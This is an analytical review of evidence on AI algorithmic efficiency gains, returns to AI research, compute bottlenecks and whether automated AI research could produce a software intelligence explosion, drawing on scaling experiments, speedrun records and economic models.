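*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists this figure beside the 2024 estimate and a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The similarity is partly a coincidence, because the price study measures the cost of running a model and the 2024 study measures the cost of training one. These costs can move in opposite directions, for example when a developer trains a small model for longer to make its answers cheaper. Scher considers the price studies weak evidence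 that catch-up in training is slower than 20 to 60 times a year.

### What past models can't reveal

Compute and methods have improved together for more than a decade, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to progress. Nobody in 2012 trained a model with the compute of 2025, so researchers have to infer how well such a model would have performed. They also can't tell whether a new method multiplies efficiency by the same amount at every scale. Ho and colleagues wanted to test this, but there were too few frontier models trained with very different amounts of compute.

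Progress after pre-training is the largest gap in the data. Companies publish little about how much compute they use for reinforcement learning, so a developer who greatly increased that compute could appear to have found better methods. Epoch AI's essay lists an estimate that the first reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with about ten times the training compute. That was a single jump, so it is weak evidence about the yearly rate of progress. The models also used more compute for each answer, which doesn't count as training compute.

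Training aimed at benchmarks could also produce false progress. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing scores on benchmarks that AI companies advertise with scores on ones they don't. Models did better on the advertised ones by 0.12 units, which is about a fifth of a year's progress and could easily be due to chance. So this kind of training probably explains only a little of the measured gain, unless it raises scores on both kinds of benchmark.

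Even a perfect division of past progress between compute and better methods wouldn't show what would happen if compute stopped growing. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most of the inventions would never have happened without cheaper computing, because researchers found them through trial and error that they couldn't otherwise have afforded. If so, some of the progress credited to better methods came from the compute that made those experiments possible, and r could fall if the stock of chips stopped growing.

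## Training experiments that test where efficiency gains come from

To find out how much a single invention contributed to efficiency gains, researchers can train their own models and change one thing at a time, though they can usually afford this only on a small scale.

### Old and new designs at small scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a team at MIT tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had inferred from past models. The oldest design the team tested was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory. The newest was a modern version of the transformer, a 2017 design that looks directly at all earlier tokens and computes how much weight to give each.

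The team took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Component | Older and newer version | Compute needed with the older version |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling of the model's internal signals | after or before each block of layers | 1.87 times as much |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting weights | SGD or AdamW | 1.67 times |
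| Encoding of word order | sinusoidal or rotary | 1.44 times |
| Activation function, a non-linear step inside each layer | GeLU or SwiGLU | 1.17 times |
| Schedule for the size of weight adjustments | several common ones | less than 1.05 times |

The combined effect of these changes is smaller than the product of their separate effects. When the team put back four older components at once, the expected loss of efficiency based on the individual results was 3.55-fold, but the measured loss was 1.33-fold. Multiplying the separate gains from the LSTM to the modern transformer gave a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't fit it. Tests that remove one component at a time can therefore exaggerate how much each one contributed.

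Some innovations were too hard to test at this size, so the team took rough figures from other research. It used a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, which is about 1/290 of 22,000.

### How a saving can grow with scale

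The missing factor could come from methods that help more as compute increases. Suppose the error above its minimum falls as C^(−0.05) with an old method and C^(−0.06) with a new one. C is compute as a multiple of some base budget at which the two methods do equally well. If the new method uses compute C, the old one needs an amount X that gives the same error:

X^(−0.05) = C^(−0.06), so X = C^1.2

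The new method therefore saves a factor of C^1.2/C, or C^0.2. It saves nothing at the base budget, a factor of 10 at 100,000 times the base and a factor of 100 at 10¹⁰ times the base. An analyst who compared models over the years would see efficiency rising steadily, even if nobody had invented anything after the new method.

The MIT team found a difference of this kind between LSTMs and transformers. It trained both at many sizes, up to 20.5 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers, and fitted exponents of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. By the same arithmetic, the transformer's compute saving grows as C^0.39. The saving was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. A transformer needs about 27 times as much compute to reach the lower loss as to reach the higher one. A transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, close to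 0.093, so the later components helped by nearly the same factor at every size.

The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for a notable model's training budget in 2023, and found a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data 3.7, and everything else about 2.6. Measured in doublings, transformers account for 72% of the gain and the rebalancing for another 16%. The historical estimate is still 6.5 times as large as this total. Better data, untested innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the difference.

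The exponents could easily be wrong, because the largest experiments used roughly 100,000 times less compute than the 2023 budget. If the curves still matched the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be 485-fold with a 25% smaller gap between the exponents and 35,860-fold with a 25% larger one. Epoch AI also points out that the saving might not keep growing with scale in the same way at larger scales. The LSTM may also be at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. The 72% share is more reliable than the total, because transformers and the rebalancing still account for most of the gain when the team varies the exponents.

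The MIT team may also have underestimated how much of the efficiency gains depends on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute. The estimated advantage is 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other, whereas the MIT team assumed a constant 2-fold advantage.

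With gains like these, the measured rate of progress depends on which method is the baseline. By the team's figures, mixture-of-experts transformers become 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM as they grow larger, but they stay exactly twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, which is a rate of zero. A fast rate measured against an old method is therefore not evidence that anyone is still improving current methods.

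### The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction

Rebalancing model size and data corrected a mistake. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. Under that rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. The rule behind Chinchilla, published two years later, increases both by a factor of roughly 3.2.

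Later researchers traced the mistake to Kaplan's experiments. The models were small, and their parameter counts left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small model. Kaplan's team also used the same length of warm-up, an initial period of smaller training updates, for every model size.

The MIT team derived a formula for how much compute the correction to Kaplan's rule saves. The original and corrected rules do almost equally well at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 7 at 10²³ FLOP. Kaplan's rule therefore wasted little compute in the range where he had tested it, but wasted more as compute budgets grew.

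But developers may not have followed the rule closely, in which case the correction saved them less. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, while the optimal number under the rule, for the compute used to train it, was about 800 billion.

### Better data or better models

The MIT team trained all its models on the same text, so it couldn't test Epoch AI's suspicion that better data accounts for much of the progress. Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment in which Patel and Han varied both the model design and the data. They took a published model design and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

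Better data alone gave a 12-fold saving over the six years, and better model designs alone gave a 3.7-fold saving. Together they gave about a 15-fold saving, or 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the separate savings would give 44-fold, so here too the combined saving seems smaller than expected.

Better data may matter less at the frontier. A small model has limited capacity, so careful selection helps it a lot, while a large model can learn something even from mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model may have to read the same text dozens of times. Forethought cites a paper claiming that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all.

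In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach, who led the MIT study, puts more weight on how developers use data. He notes that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same small collection of text many times, and could have saved a lot of compute by collecting more text of the same quality. He suspects that better quality, with the amount of text held fixed, cut the compute needed only 2- to 4-fold.

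Both experiments used published methods, public text and small models. AI companies keep secret many of their methods and much of their data, including text written by other models, so data could have contributed more or less to efficiency gains at those companies than it did in these experiments.

### Whether reinforcement learning levels off

Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning (RL), which neither experiment covers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) comparing ways to do it. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had set aside. They fitted this curve:

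R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves, R₀ is the share at the start, and C is the compute used for RL. A is the ceiling on R, M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B at about 2, as in the paper's best method, the model makes 90% of its gain by the time C reaches three times M, and 99% by ten times M.

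In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results at 100,000. DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours, on a different type of chip, for RL on R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. Leading companies have since used much more RL compute. OpenAI, for example, increased its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

Gains level off, but the ceiling depends on the method and the model. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems. Letting the model write longer answers slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth as much RL compute. The ceiling also applies only to one set of problems, on which no model can score above 100%. A developer who reaches the ceiling can still move to harder problems or a bigger model.

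Early results may not show whether a training run will level off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the first 200 training steps of two runs almost perfectly. When the researchers nearly doubled the compute, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one that also included some programming problems levelled off. Forecasts were less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics.

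Cheng and colleagues also tested whether RL lets a model solve new problems or just makes it more reliable on ones it could already solve. They gave each model 1,024 attempts at every problem. In mathematics, RL usually raised the share solved on the first attempt but lowered the share solved at least once, apparently because the model stopped using some approaches that occasionally worked. On BoxNet, a puzzle the model rarely solved before RL, training raised the first-attempt share from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share solved at least once from 34% to 51%. RL can therefore widen the range of problems a model solves, but a higher first-attempt score isn't enough to show that it has done so.

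### Contests to train a small GPT faster

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides a longer record of people improving one small model. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. According to METR (2026), 36 people submitted 77 successive records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

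*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record time was 3 minutes in January 2025, hardly changed until July, and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds in about three months.

The 31-fold speed-up greatly overstates how fast people were inventing better methods. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to techniques they adapted, and only 1.6 to new inventions. Much of the early progress came from catching up with existing research. Gundlach instead measures from the original GPT-2 in 2019 and estimates that efficiency at this scale has grown about 1.6-fold a year.

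According to Karpathy, who wrote the contest's starting code, the cost of matching the full-sized GPT-2 fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73, or roughly 2.5-fold a year (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cheaper chips explain part of this drop. Gundlach estimates that the price of computation fell about tenfold between 2019 and 2024. Adjusting for that leaves a 60-fold gain over seven years, or about 1.8-fold a year.

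These rates are close to the 1.57-fold a year that Patel and Han measured, and well below the threefold that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from past models. Patel and Han's figure, unlike the speedrun's, includes gains from better data, so the two agree less closely than they appear to. But we would expect slower progress in small models if many gains grow with scale.

Some ideas from the speedrun also work in much larger models. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, were trained with Muon, an optimiser that a contestant invented. Other tricks probably work only at one size, and the contest's founder has said that some aren't likely to scale.

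Small models also make it possible to try a huge number of ideas. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes AI agents that did about 10,000 runs on a version of the contest in which they could change little besides the optimiser and its settings. The company reports that the agents reduced the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930, or 2%. Each run took an average of 1.4 GPU-hours, so the whole search used about 14,000 GPU-hours, far less than Khatri and colleagues' largest single run.

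### Finding ideas that work only at scale

Small experiments can lead researchers to reject methods that would work better at larger scale. Suppose the new method in the worked example starts out three times less efficient than the old one, but its relative efficiency still grows as C^0.2. It matches the old method only at 243 times the base budget, because 243^0.2 = 3. A researcher limited to 100 times the base budget would find it less efficient and drop it. At 10¹⁰ times the base budget, it would be about 33 times more efficient than the old method.

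Khatri and colleagues found that RL training on smaller batches of problems looked better with little compute but worse with more. They therefore fitted a curve to each method's early results and compared the predicted performance ceilings. Researchers can compare fitted exponents in the same way for pre-training, but Kaplan's rule also came from fitted curves, and it failed outside the range he had tested.

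More compute therefore helps researchers find better methods as well as benefit from them. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had discovered the transformer. With today's compute budgets, even a badly built transformer might beat an LSTM by 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold, and researchers could hardly miss it. At the scale of the MIT team's smallest comparisons, they would have to pick it out from dozens of minor improvements.

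These experiments are another reason to think that r could fall if compute stopped growing. Forethought adds that past data could also underestimate r. AI researchers with a fixed but much larger stock of chips than today's could test ideas that nobody has yet been able to try at a useful scale. Experiments on small models can't show how many of those ideas would work.

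## Statistical estimates of research returns and the compute bottleneck

A software feedback loop accelerates only if r is above 1, which means that efficiency more than doubles each time research input doubles. Researchers have estimated r from the records of several fields, but computing power was growing in all of them. The main dispute is over how much lower r would be if AI provided far more labour while the stock of chips stayed fixed.

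### Estimates from several fields

The best data come from image recognition. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which Epoch AI measured research input by the number of researchers in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled about every nine months, so an r of 1.4 means research input doubled about every 13 months. If efficiency had doubled only every 16 months, as Hernandez and Brown found with a different method, the same growth in research input would give an r of about 0.8. The choice of efficiency estimate alone can therefore move r across the threshold.

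| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed for training) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. It is a median efficiency gain of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

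Eth and Davidson adjust these figures for a future in which AI does the research. Gains made after pre-training multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities might double it again. Their best guess is therefore about 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 because fixed hardware would limit experiments.

One modeller estimated the size of each of these adjustments. He started from 1.4, doubled it to account for better capabilities, and raised it to about 4 to account for progress after pre-training. He then cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would have no new scales of hardware to explore, and to 1.2 because returns should diminish faster as software approaches its physical limits. His range was 0.4 to 3.6. Every step is a judgement, and making any of the cuts slightly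 larger would have brought the central estimate below 1.

### Estimates for language models

For language models, researchers usually work from the growth of AI companies' inputs. If research input combines compute and labour, and efficiency has grown steadily, then

r = ln a / (w ln k + (1 − w) ln l)

Here a, k and l are the factors by which efficiency, compute and labour grow each year, and w is the weight of compute in research. One AI safety researcher made an informal estimate with a = 3.5, k = 4 and l = 1.6. He set w at 0.4 because he guessed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would be 2.5 times slower, and 10^0.4 is about 2.5. These inputs give an r of 1.5.

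That value assumes compute and labour grow together. If AI doubles the labour but compute stays fixed, research input rises only by a factor of 2^(1−w), so the loop accelerates only if (1 − w) × r is above 1. Here the product is 0.9, just below the threshold.

Another calculation used OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025, when compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. Compute took about two thirds of the research budget. With efficiency growing threefold a year, r is just under 1, and holding compute fixed reduces it to about 0.3.

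Both calculations used efficiency growth rates of 3 to 3.5 times a year, well below Epoch AI's more recent estimate of about 10 times. The table shows the effect of the higher rate.

| Efficiency growth per year | Informal estimate (w = 0.4): r, then with compute fixed | OpenAI estimate (w = 0.67): r, then with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.3, then 0.8 | 0.95, then 0.3 |
| 3.5 times | 1.5, then 0.9 | 1.1, then 0.4 |
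| 10 times | 2.8, then 1.7 | 2.0, then 0.7 |

At 10 times a year, the informal estimate is well above the threshold, but the OpenAI estimate is still below it. Using the higher rate may also overstate r. If AI companies achieved part of the tenfold gain by spending more on data, that spending should also count as research input, which would lower r.

The fixed-compute figures also assume that doubling training efficiency doubles the research labour that AI can supply. The person who made the informal estimate thought this was about right. Others think a doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings of labour, because the models also become more capable. That would double every fixed-compute figure in the table, raising the OpenAI estimate above 1 at tenfold efficiency growth and the informal estimate above 1 at every rate shown. The value of extra capability, which nobody has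 measured well, therefore matters about as much as the efficiency rate.

### How fixed compute could cap the speed of research

These calculations assume that extra labour can always make up for missing compute, though inefficiently. Sceptics disagree because machine learning relies on experiments. They argue that once researchers have made the best use of their chips, more thinking won't make an experiment finish sooner. Ideas also get harder to find, so later discoveries need more experiments than earlier ones.

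A ten-day research project might consist of eight days of thinking and coding and two days of waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 days, which is 3.6 times as fast overall. If AI does that work instantly, the project still takes two days, so speeding up 80% of research can make the whole at most 5 times as fast (1/0.2).

In practice, researchers can partly replace one input with another, for instance by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Economists often represent this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula:

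Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- Y is the pace of software progress, as a multiple of today's pace.
- K is the compute available for research and L is the labour, human or AI, both as multiples of today's amounts.
- α is the weight of compute, so the two inputs have equal weight when α is 0.5.
- ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ).

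When ρ is below 0, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so each is of limited use without more of the other. Suppose K stays at 1, α is 0.5 and ρ is −0.2. As labour grows without limit, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero and Y approaches 0.5^(−5) = 32. Even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would therefore speed up progress by at most a factor of 32.

| ρ | σ | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
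|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

Epoch AI used this formula to argue against a long software explosion. It had no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it used one from American manufacturing, where σ is about 0.7 and ρ about −0.4. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that this value of ρ would cap progress at about six times today's pace. It reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings of about 2 to 100 times today's pace.

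The ceiling also depends heavily on α, the weight on compute, so agreeing on ρ alone wouldn't settle the dispute. Forethought keeps α at 0.5 throughout. With K at 1, the ceiling is α^(1/ρ). The ten-day project is the case where α is 0.2 and ρ is −1. If ρ is −0.2, the ceiling is about 98 when α is 0.4, as in the informal estimate above, but less than 8 when α is two thirds, as in the OpenAI estimate.

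### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the manufacturing figure with one from AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Their approach was to look at how companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to staff:

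ln(K/H) = σ ln(W/P) + constant

K/H is research compute per employee, and W/P is the average wage divided by the price of compute. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in W/P leads companies to use 2% more compute per employee.

The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that compute and labour are easy to substitute for each other. But if researchers need to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, a fixed amount of compute allows fewer useful experiments as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that used the number of these near-frontier experiments a company could run as the input, and estimated a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without more experiments.

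The two versions give opposite answers because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. In both, the companies devoted a growing share of their research spending to compute. If companies spend a larger share on an input as it gets cheaper, they are probably using it in place of something else, but if they do so as it gets more expensive, they probably can't do without it.

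The condition for the loop to accelerate depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r itself must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 after the reduction for fixed compute. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if proportional improvements get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

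The available data don't show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has estimated that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to final training runs, which would mean that experiments used nine times as much compute as those runs. An incorrect ratio matters little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if the true ratio changed, the second version could be badly wrong, because it effectively assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant.

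That assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation. The equation can then fit the data very closely, as it does, without any independent information about research compute. Headcounts included sales and operations staff, and some wages came from job advertisements. Adding training compute to the equation changed the estimate, which Whitfill and Wu note shouldn't have happened if the simpler version were right. This is a reason to distrust the estimate of 2.58, but not good evidence for a value near zero.

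### Whether AI researchers could get around the limit

Forethought argues that AI research should be less constrained than manufacturing. Factory studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, but a software explosion would increase labour by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. A survey of only eight AI researchers gives thin evidence on the effect of better workers. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee.

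Estimates of ρ also depend on how much time firms have to adjust. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers can't use them well with the same machines. Over decades, firms redesign production around the inputs they have, and long-run estimates of ρ are closer to zero. Forethought suggests that AI researchers who think quickly could reorganise their work in days or weeks. It gives an extreme example, credited to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which an unlimited number of AI researchers work out an experiment's arithmetic in their heads and need no separate compute. This is hopelessly impractical, but it shows that a model with a hard ceiling can't be exactly right in the limit.

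A more practical argument is that researchers need compute only to run experiments. When training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the second input grows along with labour. Sceptics can answer that the experiments that matter use models close in size to the latest ones. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms don't make these experiments more plentiful, because they increase the effective compute for experiments and for final training runs by the same factor.

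Forethought replies that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it didn't. But some older inventions save more compute as models grow, so measured efficiency could have kept rising even if researchers were finding less.

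A maximum speed of progress below 10 times today's also seems implausible to Forethought, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. An unlimited number of automated researchers could improve every part of the software, catch errors before an experiment starts, stop experiments as soon as the result is clear and learn more from small models. These estimates are intuitions informed by conversations with human AI researchers. Forethought accepts that a sceptic could argue for a lower ceiling, and there are no measurements at such speeds to prove either side wrong.

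Compute would also have to limit every route to better AI. Researchers can improve prompts, the software around a model or model-generated training data, and some of this work needs few large experiments. Forethought therefore compares research to a search in which only one route has to succeed, whereas the CES formula treats it as a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link.

These alternatives help only if a large number of AI researchers can make good use of them. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running more agents in parallel solves many problems sooner but adds little ability to solve harder ones. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He compares these results with models of an intelligence explosion, which assume much larger gains. His extrapolation to a billion agents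 goes far beyond the data, as do the extrapolations he criticises. He acknowledges that better ways of dividing up the work could change the result.

Forethought concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that developers could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. It expects bottlenecks within that range to make little difference early on, but in the table above, progress with 1,000 times the labour is already a third as fast at ρ = −0.2 as at ρ = 0.

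Hardware probably wouldn't stay fixed in any case. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that improve one another, together with an economy whose growth pays for more research. In the model, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors made growth explosive within six years. Bottlenecks didn't prevent this as long as automation spread fast enough. So a ceiling on software research alone may not rule out an explosion, but it may mean that one takes years instead of a few months.

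### How strong the loop was in 2026

The estimates above describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead calculated how strong the loop already was, measuring capability by the ECI. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which two other factors multiply r, is

r × c × s > 1

Here c is the number of index points a model gains when training efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), and s is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point.

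For r, they assumed that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. They based the growth in research effort on staff numbers, which grew 2- to 3-fold a year, and the global stock of AI chips, which grew about 3.3-fold. For c, they used 6.5, the slope of a line fitted to models' ECI scores and training compute. Each extra ECI point would therefore have to raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

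Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual increase has been at most about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. Studies at that time hadn't found a clear gain in engineers' productivity. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain, or about 9% a point, compounded. Staff probably overestimated the gain, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration. Their figures give a strength of just under 0.6 in the formula.

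The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point has probably been rising. Suppose staff were only 1.2 times as productive halfway through the 16 points and 4 times as productive at the end. The second half would have added about 15% a point, right at the threshold. To average 15% over all 16 points, the total gain would have to be almost 12-fold. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about that size in the later poll, but they were using a more capable internal model, so the gain per point was smaller.

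A different correction weakens the loop. Research effort rises less than staff productivity, because it also depends on compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a weight of one third in research, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. The loop's strength would then be about 0.2.

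The result also depends on the assumed efficiency rate. If efficiency rose tenfold each year instead of threefold, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%, which would seem to reverse the conclusion. But a tenfold gain is inconsistent with the other inputs. If each factor of e is worth 6.5 points, the efficiency gain would add about 15 points a year and fivefold growth in training compute would add another 10 or so, whereas the index has been rising by only 14 or 15 points a year in total.

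A lower value of c solves most of this problem. The estimate of 6.5 comes from a line fitted across models with different methods, so it probably exaggerates the effect of compute. The LLaMA families imply about 4 points. With that value, tenfold efficiency growth puts the threshold at about 12%, and 9% is again below it.

Research effort may also have grown much faster than threefold in 2026. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding assistance rose 100-fold in six months. If efficiency gains didn't speed up to match, r would now be below 1. Cunningham and colleagues left this increase out because they didn't know how large the share was. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's economists, Whitfill and Cunningham, call the whole calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and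 they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Naam is more pessimistic. He estimates the loop's strength at 0.1 to 0.2, so it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. He thinks returns diminish at every step and would still do so if AI did all the research. He also cites records of how often models still need help. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, for instance, OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. He expects a runaway loop to require a major conceptual breakthrough.

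Naam's estimate is close to the 0.2 that Cunningham and colleagues' figures give when labour has a weight of one third. The two calculations may therefore disagree more about how much of a person's productivity gain turns into faster research than about AI's usefulness. But they may measure strength slightly differently, so the match could be a coincidence.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that Naam also argued that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled, which counts against this claim, though not directly against his estimate of the loop. The same article describes a model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find and that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. This makes an explosion less likely but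 doesn't exclude one, because r can be above 1 even when ideas get harder to find.

### Experiments that could measure substitution

AI companies could measure much of this directly. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then comparing how much progress they make. Because this would be expensive, they suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to survey managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

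The survey would probably be too imprecise to show whether progress has a ceiling when compute is fixed. In the CES formula with equal weights, doubling the labour makes progress 1.40 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 1.41 times as fast if ρ is 0. No manager could tell these apart, although the first value of ρ limits progress to 32 times its current speed and the second sets no limit. With 100 times the labour, progress would be 6 and 10 times as fast, a difference that an experiment might detect. A company could increase labour that much for a trial only by using AI. The result would still depend on whether the extra agents can do the whole job, since a team might stall because the agents choose poor experiments rather than because it lacks compute.

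Other researchers have suggested randomising only the compute budget and counting how many useful improvements each team finds. They also want to know how often methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. If most do, AI researchers could make progress with small experiments, and a fixed stock of chips would matter less. But checking this at the scale of leading models takes as much compute as training one, which only a few companies can afford.

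Measuring the strength of the present loop requires a different trial. Cunningham and colleagues call for a randomised study of how much productivity rises with extra capability. A company could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare their research output and divide the difference by the gap in ECI points. This would replace the staff surveys with a measured value of s. Companies could also, without running a trial, publish how much they spend on researchers, on experiments and on running AI for research. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on running AI for research, although it is the input AI companies have been increasing fastest.

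## Tests of AI systems doing AI research

The most direct way to measure how much AI speeds up work is to randomly choose which tasks people can use it on. METR did this with programmers in 2025, but by early 2026 it could no longer rely on the method. Most later evidence comes from tests in which AI agents, models that can run code and use other tools, attempt a piece of research on their own.

### METR's trials with software developers

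In a 2025 trial, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the models were much weaker than today's, but the misjudgement still matters. Anthropic cites METR's research on such overestimates as one reason to think its staff's fourfold productivity estimate was somewhat too high.

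METR then ran a follow-up with newer models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest a material speed-up, and that the true effect was probably larger than the raw data show. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to make that work faster.

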